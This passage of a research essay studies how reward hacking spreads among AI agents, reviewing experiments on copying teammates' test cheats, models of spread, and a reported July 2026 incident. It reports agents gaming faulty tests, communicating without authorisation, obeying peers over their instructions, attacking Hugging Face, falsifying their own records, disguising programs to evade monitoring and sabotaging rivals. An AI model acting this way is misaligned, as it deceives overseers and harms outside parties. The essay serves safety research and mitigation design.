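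Permission alone doesn't easily explain some results. A header saying that the record was only for information should have weakened any permission it gave, but GPT-4.1 still cheated 80% of the time, compared with 86% without the header. When a chat message showed the cheater endorsing its own approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. If agents were looking for a teammate's approval, the message should have increased cheating, but they responded much more to an automatic label.

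The method explanation accounts for the agents that copied a rejected cheat, but many agents did not need to be shown a method. Luna cheated 44% of the time with an empty record and only the sentence about acceptance, so it could often find a cheat on its own. Zhong and colleagues found the same in older models that saw no teammates. On one of their problem sets, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions but only 1% with instructions to stop and report flawed tests. The instructions did not change its ability to find a cheat. A teammate's code may still make a cheat easier to think of, or save the agent some work.

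A third possibility is that agents learn from the record that honest work fails. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. Cheating rose to 14%, from zero in equally small teams with an empty record, although these agents had not seen an accepted cheat or a way to cheat. Agents that did see accepted cheats may not have recognised them as cheats, and may have taken their acceptance as a sign that the test was right. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna.

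Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, compared with 32% if that record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Agents that continued in the same conversation could have carried over a sense of permission, a general method or their own earlier behaviour, but evidently little of this passed through the notes.

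Permission and method probably both contribute, though permission has stronger experimental support. Neither has to come from an agent, since an automatic check can give permission and an unsigned snippet can supply a method. Copying would be selective for agents only if an agent cheated because others like it did. Bito and colleagues found signs that some models respond to an audience, but the cheater's endorsement was ineffective, which suggests that this kind of influence had little effect on Luna.

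An experimenter could measure such an influence by placing the same agent-written cheat in the same record and attributing it to a teammate, to a program that generates code at random, or to nobody. Each version would appear labeled as accepted, labeled as rejected, and unlabeled. Luna would be a poor choice for the accepted versions because it copies accepted cheats nearly every time. Terra would be a better choice because its rate could still rise or fall, since one accepted cheat raised it from 17% to only 58%.

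### News about a peer

Vaid cites a study of rule-following as further evidence that what happens to others influences models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. Each model read about an environmental regulation and then recommended one of five suppliers. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with the required certificate charged $5,200. Averaged over different wordings and fines, the models' rates of recommending a certified supplier ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

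In some trials, the request ended with news about the company's Austin office. When the office had been fined for using an uncertified supplier, compliance with a weakly enforced version of the rule rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. When the office had avoided an audit, compliance tended to fall, but the drop was reliable in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (41 points) and Grok (28 points).

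The peer in these messages was an office of people, not another AI system. An office still counts as an agent here, but the messages also changed the expected cost of breaking the rule. A certified supplier cost $2,400 more. Under the weakly enforced rule, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. The news from Austin described an actual audit and a $4,800 fine. With a fine that large, complying is cheaper whenever the chance of an audit is above 50%.

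A model that only weighed consequences might respond just as strongly to a table of audit statistics as to news about a peer. Okamoto and colleagues did not test such a table, so their results show that news about a peer affects compliance, but not whether the information has to involve a peer. The strongest pressure they tested did not involve peers. When the employee asked for fast delivery and only uncertified suppliers could provide it, every model's compliance with the weakly enforced rule fell to 9% or less.

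### Networks and warnings

Vaid also tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent. He built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours from the previous round. In every network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. In some networks each agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and in others the links were random.

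On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

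About a third of the agents in this experiment worked on a second problem, and none of these 3,055 agents cheated. Their networks had a planted cheater too, so exposure to a cheat was not always enough to make agents copy it. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one programming problem. The experiment also had no non-agent condition, because every piece of code came from a neighbouring agent. A matching control would pass the same code along the same links as unsigned files.

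The silent honest agents did not stop the spread, even though they made up a quarter of each network. *NormGym* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents learn a group's rules, suggests a possible reason. Agents' beliefs about the rules improved most after they had broken one themselves, less after they saw another agent break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One agent saw 173 compliant moves that contradicted its belief and changed that belief only after it broke a rule itself.

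Explicit warnings worked better. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks where honest agents warned that the test was faulty, compared with 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent.

| Message | Approval of the cheat | Cheated without the message | Cheated with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest warning in the team chat | None | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| Honest agent's note in the record that it had stopped | Accepted | 81 of 84 | 78 of 84 |
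| One warning, with one cheater among six teammates | None | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Two warnings, with one cheater among six teammates | None | 61 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The chat warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when it was labelled accepted. An honest agent's warning therefore often failed to prevent cheating when an automatic check had accepted the cheat.

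None of these experiments compared a warning from an agent with the same text from a mechanism. The unsigned note about the faulty test also reduced cheating, which suggests that information about the test can help even without a speaker. But Vaid tested that note on accepted cheats and most of the chat warnings on unlabelled ones, so their effects can't be compared directly.

### Why the models rank differently

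Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. After seeing three accepted cheats, Luna cheated 100% of the time, GPT-4.1 94% and Terra 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern, with some Claude models copying often and GPT-5.5 hardly ever. They trained two small open models until they regularly cheated on coding tasks, then gave these models' solutions to 14 other models as examples from the team. Each example had supposedly passed an automatic grader on a different task. For each of the 14 models, the copying rate was the share of its submissions that contained a confirmed cheat.

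| Model | Ten references, convincing cheats | Ten references, less convincing cheats | Convincing cheats, after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
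| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model failed on its first attempt, and counts a problem if any later attempt contained a cheat, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Most of the remaining open models stayed close to zero in the first two columns. When the references came from source models that had missed part of the training, no model cheated more than 2.1% of the time. The cheating references therefore caused nearly all of the copying. But those references always came with a teammate, a passing grade and a method, so these results can't separate the effects of the three.

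Vaid tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, while Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and earlier Claude models, so the two studies do not disagree about any model. New versions can behave quite differently from their predecessors. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions and took disapproved actions far more often than GPT-5.5, although such behaviour remained rare. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7 in the same test, so Opus 5.5's perfect record may continue a trend.

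The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to stop, while Hu and colleagues' agents had neither. Such instructions help more with some models than with others. On some problems in *ImpossibleBench*, giving models a way to hand the task to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A model that follows rules closely could therefore do well in Vaid's study and badly in Hu and colleagues'.

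The studies also differ in whether honest work could succeed. Vaid's tests were faulty, so honest solutions always failed, and his agents could run the tests before submitting. Hu and colleagues used hard but solvable problems, so a strong model often had no need to cheat. This may partly explain GPT-5.5's near-zero rate, which rose to 24.9% on problems where its first attempt had failed and it had seen the error. Weak models may instead have low rates because they can't get the cheat to work.

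Models' rankings by cheating rate can change even within one study. Llama 3.3 70B did not cheat after seeing ten convincing reference cheats, but it cheated on 16.0% of problems when the same source wrote a plan for it to follow. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 84.9% of problems after seeing the reference cheats and on 6.4% when given a plan. Some models seem more influenced by examples and others by instructions, so a model's cheating rate in one kind of team is a poor guide to its rate in another.

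## What selectivity implies for the spread of unsafe strategies

Agent-selectivity matters for safety because unsafe strategies spread when observers copy them. An agent-selective learner ignores accidents and traces that have no named author. Selectivity should therefore keep unsafe strategies from spreading through those sources, but they can still spread through peers, possibly more than before.

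### Testing the premises

Many agents can reach the same strategy independently, and selectivity in imitation has no effect when they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents gave a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, exactly the same name. The agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Someone who saw only the behaviour could easily mistake it for imitation.

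In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson distinguishes two ways many agents could become unsafe together. In agent-agent spread, ideas or behaviours pass from one agent to another. In environment-agent spread, something in a shared environment, such as a widely used website or a company's common codebase, affects every agent that encounters it.

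Selectivity can block only part of environment-agent spread. A selective learner is less likely to copy a cheat demonstrated in an unsigned file in the shared environment. But if the environment contains an impossible task, many agents may each decide to cheat without having seen a demonstration.

The premise about ignoring traces is also too strong. A learner with a high selectivity score may still copy mechanisms fairly often. It might also sensibly ignore an accident, such as a crash that happens to make a test pass, because the crash contains no plan, but still use an unsigned file, which may contain a method that someone worked out carefully. The language models in earlier sections often adopted answers with no speaker, and GPT-5.6 Luna copied an unsigned cheat as often as a teammate's, so the models tested so far may not have the selectivity that the argument depends on.

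Unsafe strategies could spread more through peers if training makes agents more willing to follow one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents, under another agent's direction, was an important reason its agents deferred to their peers in a July 2026 incident. Such training could raise a model's copying rate for peers without changing how it treats unsigned files, which would increase both its agent-selectivity and the spread of unsafe strategies.

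### A simple model of spread

Suppose that n observers see each instance of a strategy, and that a fraction f of them see it attributed to an agent. They copy it with probability c_agent when they see that attribution and c_other when they do not. The expected number of new copies from each instance is

R = n [f c_agent + (1 − f) c_other]

Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease its reproduction number. If six observers copy at a rate of 0.3 when they see an agent's name and 0.05 when they don't, R is 6 × (0.15 + 0.025) = 1.05 when half of them see an agent's name, and 6 × (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6 when a fifth do. If they copy at 0.3 regardless of the source, R is 1.8 for any f.

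| Copying rate with attribution / without | R at f = 0.2 | R at f = 0.5 | R at f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.84 | 1.65 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When R is below 1, each round of copying is smaller on average than the last. If R is 0.6, one original leads to an average of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1.5 copies in total. If R is 1.8, it leads to an average of about 19 copies in the fifth round alone. For the selective learner in the top row, R reaches 1 when f is about 47%.

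A strategy with an R just above 1 will probably still die out. If exactly three of the six observers see an agent's name, there is a 29% chance that nobody copies the original and about an 88% chance that the strategy eventually dies out. With an R of 1.8, the chance that it dies out is about 19%. These figures assume that observers decide independently and that every copy reaches six new observers. In a small team, the same agents would see several copies, and the strategy would soon run out of new observers.

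The table also shows that the benefit comes from the low copying rate for unattributed work, not from selectivity as such. A learner that rarely copies anything has a selectivity of zero but is safer than either selective learner. The third-row learner is the most selective of the four, but it spreads the strategy more than the indifferent second-row learner once f exceeds about 56%. Training that raised selectivity by making peers more persuasive would be harmful in this model.

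Copying rates should exclude what agents would have done anyway. Luna's 20% cheating rate after an unsigned cheat would give an R of 1.2 with six observers, but only 0.8 after subtracting its cheating rate when no cheat is in view. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Competition from honest work

The simple model leaves out honest work, which competes with cheats for observers' attention. Hu and colleagues include it in a theorem about chains of coding agents. Each agent makes several attempts at a set of tasks. Before each attempt, it sees k pieces of the previous agent's work that passed an automatic test. Let x be the share of those passing pieces that are cheats.

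When x is small, the chance that the agent sees one cheat among its k references is roughly kx. It then produces a successful cheat of its own with probability θ₁. When it sees no cheats, it passes without cheating with probability u₀. The share of cheats in its own passing work is therefore about

x_next ≈ R x, where R = k θ₁ / u₀

A small share of cheats grows from one agent to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose k is 5 and θ₁ is 0.1. If agents pass honestly 40% of the time, R is 1.25, so a 2% share of cheats grows to about 2.5%. If they pass honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.625, and the share falls to about 1.25%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but the more capable ones supply more honest examples.

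The two models are closely related. If every agent makes the same number of attempts, agents view each passing piece k/u₀ times on average in later attempts. With k = 3 and u₀ = 0.5, this gives six views, the same number as in the simple model, and θ₁ corresponds to the copying rate. In Hu and colleagues' chains, every reference came from a teammate. To allow for unattributed work, one could replace θ₁ with an average of the rates for attributed and unattributed cheats, weighted by f.

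The theorem assumes that the references are independent random draws, so the same piece can appear twice. It also assumes that an agent's response depends only on how many cheats it sees and stays the same along the chain, and that agents never cheat unless they have seen a cheat and sometimes succeed honestly. The theorem covers only small shares of cheats, so a large initial share could still grow when R is below 1.

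Hu and colleagues estimated R for two Gemini models on all their tasks and on a set that each model found hard. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheats came with comments that justified them. It was below 1 in every other case, including the same model and tasks without such comments. The chains grew and shrank in line with these estimates.

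A further experiment mixed extra honest solutions into the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. The theorem predicted that cheating would stop growing once these extra solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent. Three chains per condition is a small sample, but this is good evidence that honest examples can suppress a cheat without making any agent less willing to copy it.

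Some of the assumptions fail in practice. The justifications in the growing chains became more persuasive over time, so agents' responses did not stay the same. Luna also sometimes cheated without having seen any cheating. If agents can start cheating on their own, cheating never dies out completely, however low R is.

Chance also matters. If each attempt has a 2% probability of producing a cheat, an agent has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. A weak strategy is therefore more likely to survive in a system that does a lot of work. Hu and colleagues also found that several orchestrators, which assign tasks to other agents, chose the cheating coder, whose record of passed tests looked better, more often than an honest version of the same model. An orchestrator can therefore expose more agents to a cheat without cheating itself.

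### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unsafe behaviour spreading among agents began in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public models. Some of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. In July 2026, several hundred of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

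Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the AI evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

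Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. The share rose rapidly from about 20% once one agent had confirmed that a method of attack worked.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the presence of peers mattered. One reacted to the board with "We've found other agents!" According to Anderson, another justified continuing the attack by writing "peers doing it". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes a third, which wrote "We should obey collective" and, after some delay, seems to have agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents knew the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

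OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four causes, alongside reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. It describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

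None of this establishes that the agents were agent-selective. The board gave them useful information as well as examples to follow, and the attack grew fastest just after an agent had shown that it could work. An unsigned notice with the same information might have drawn in nearly as many agents. Some agents were also following assignments, which is different from imitation. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent.

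The shared environment also explains part of the pattern. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers, and this belief motivated much of the later activity. They had read this in a published paper rather than learned it from a peer, and it was not true of OpenAI's version.

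Anderson adds that agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. Agents also often discovered messaging independently. OpenAI cleared an earlier board in early July when it rebuilt the software store, and agents created new ones within days. The agent that started the main board did not know that another had appeared about five hours earlier. It later thought that others had discovered messaging by themselves, although its own message had inspired many of them.

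Some strategies on the board spread less than others. Agents also shared ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in only about 7% of the transcripts. These methods were difficult and appeared late, so this is not a controlled comparison with the attack. But agents saw both on the same board, so a strategy did not become popular just because a peer shared it.

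The evidence is also weaker because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so the counts are probably more reliable than its summaries of why agents acted as they did.

### Lost and disguised authors

Whether selectivity slows the spread of a strategy depends on what learners believe about its source, which may differ from the source recorded in a file. Agents often save work in shared files without the author's name. Hu and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a coder trained to cheat and three ordinary coders worked on the same task, and another agent used their anonymous files and test results to write the team's final answer.

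The cheat often survived when none of the ordinary coders had passed the test, especially if Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the final answer. It almost disappeared when at least one of them had passed and so provided an honest alternative. Removing names was not enough to prevent copying. Hu and colleagues did not run a version with names, so it is unknown whether names would have made the cheat more common.

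Learners may also recognise unsigned work as an agent's. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file somewhere, usually as a reminder to itself. Other agents found it and realised they could communicate in the same place. Although the note was not addressed to them, it had much the same effect as a message from a peer. In the simple model, f should therefore include observers who infer an agent as well as those who see a name.

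A mechanism can also be mistaken for an agent. During the incident, agents set up programs that sent information back to the board after the agents had stopped running. A reader could easily take such a post for one from an active peer, and a learner that copied only agents might then copy it. The post would be a new form of replay, with no agent still running behind it to respond.

Agents sometimes disguise the source of an action. Anthropic assigned three agents to convert the same software, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began to sabotage one another's work. One planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Another had a program that shut down competing work, and gave it a name that suggested routine system monitoring. If learners trust peers more than mechanisms, or the reverse,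 other agents have a reason to fake the more trusted source.

### Contagion and resistance in other groups

Unsafe tendencies can also spread without a specific strategy to copy. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), Chang, Luss and colleagues had groups of three language models play more than 3,500 repeated games in which they could cooperate or betray one another. Each game lasted five rounds, with a short conversation before each decision. The models answered yes-or-no questions about their values before and after playing.

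In some games, all three players had neutral instructions to compete. In others, one player had neutral instructions, one had instructions to value others' well-being, and one had instructions to win by any means, including deception. The table shows the average change in the neutral player's answers across four antisocial traits, such as believing that the ends justify the means.

| Model | All players neutral | One malicious and one benevolent player |
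|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 points | +35 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 points | +23 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 points | +2 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 points | −7 points |

The mixed groups made Llama and DeepSeek considerably more antisocial, and the benevolent player evidently did not cancel the malicious player's influence. But both models also changed when nobody had malicious instructions, so competition accounts for part of the effect. The other two models changed little or in the opposite direction, so this kind of spread is not inevitable.

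The study measured answers to a questionnaire and had no non-agent condition. A closer test of agent-selectivity would give the neutral player the same sequence of betrayals but tell it that a random program had chosen them. If its answers changed as much as before, the neutral player would be responding to what happened in the game rather than to the character of another agent.

Repeating the neutral player's instructions before every response was meant as a remedy, but it increased antisocial answers in most cases, perhaps because the instructions began by calling the model a competitive player. Adding statements about values that the model had endorsed before the game worked much better, and DeepSeek's rise on the four traits disappeared while Llama's shrank. So it may be possible to make a model less susceptible without teaching it anything about sources.

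Other evidence on spread is also mixed. Anderson cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to mitigate at present, but he suggests that researchers may struggle to invent ideas as contagious as those that would emerge in real groups. He also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on biases that pass between agents through subtle associations in text. Such biases would be much harder to filter, and they would also be hard to block with selectivity because the text need not contain anything that looks like a strategy.

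Some agents in the Hugging Face incident resisted. OpenAI describes agents that called the attack unethical and left the board, others that rejected a proposal to contact a dataset's owner, and a few that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published its account, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. In OpenAI's examples, some agents did try to stop parts of the group's activity, but none alerted a person.

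Resistance to misconduct can spread by the same routes as misconduct. In Anthropic's experiment on conflict over the software, agents sometimes explained their instructions to one another, apologised for sabotage and agreed to wait for a human. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end. The groups had only three members, and all three had to agree before a run counted as a truce, so the result does not show how far one cooperative agent could influence a larger group. But it suggests that blocking all influence between peers would remove some useful corrections.

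### Labelling shared work

Labeling every file with its author could backfire if learners are agent-selective. In the simple model, it would raise f to 1 and R from 1.05 to 1.8. Removing every name would lower R to 0.3, provided that learners did not guess that an agent had written the work. But it would reduce the spread of useful repairs by the same factor as cheats, because names do not distinguish safe work from unsafe work.

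A label recording the result of an independent review could do better. Suppose learners copy approved work 30% of the time and other work 5% of the time, and the reviewer approves 90% of honest solutions and 20% of cheats. With six observers, a cheat would have an R of 6 × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6, while an honest solution would have an R of 6 × (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 1.65. Hiding most authors' names, so that f fell to 0.2, would give both cheats and honest solutions an R of 0.6.

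This assumes that learners pay attention to the review. Most of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so it may be safer to withhold rejected work altogether. Hu and colleagues show that such a filter multiplies R by the ratio of two approval rates:

R_filtered = R × (approval rate for cheats / approval rate for other passing work)

In the fastest-growing Gemini chains (estimated R of 3.40), a reviewer that approved 90% of other passing work would have to approve fewer than about 26% of cheats to stop them growing. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the work had passed the automatic test, so hiding that result from them would help.

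Stable names also let learners find out which sources are reliable. Anthropic gave a model reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the model could identify the liar, but nobody warned it that any of them might be unreliable. At the highest rate of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, compared with 62% for the Sonnet models. Without names, a model could have learned from a contradiction that one report was false, but not which scout to distrust in future.

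Training agents to discount their peers might protect them from a liar but would probably make them worse at combining what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options when the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. The decisive facts were spread among them, so they had to share what they knew and trust one another's information. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

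The labels also need protection from the agents they describe. In the July incident, agents falsified parts of their own records and eventually gained administrator access to the system that held the board. A separate system that agents cannot alter should therefore attach each label. Even if learners ignored the labels, investigators could use them to trace a cheat to its origin and tell whether ten agents had each invented it or had copied it from one another.

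OpenAI's planned response depends on whether an instruction is authorised, not on whether its source is an agent. It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when peers are persuasive. If this works, a model should refuse an unauthorised instruction whether it appears in a teammate's message or in an unsigned file. Anderson warns that such training could also make agents hold too firmly to their assigned goals, so that they resist correction or take extreme action to achieve them.
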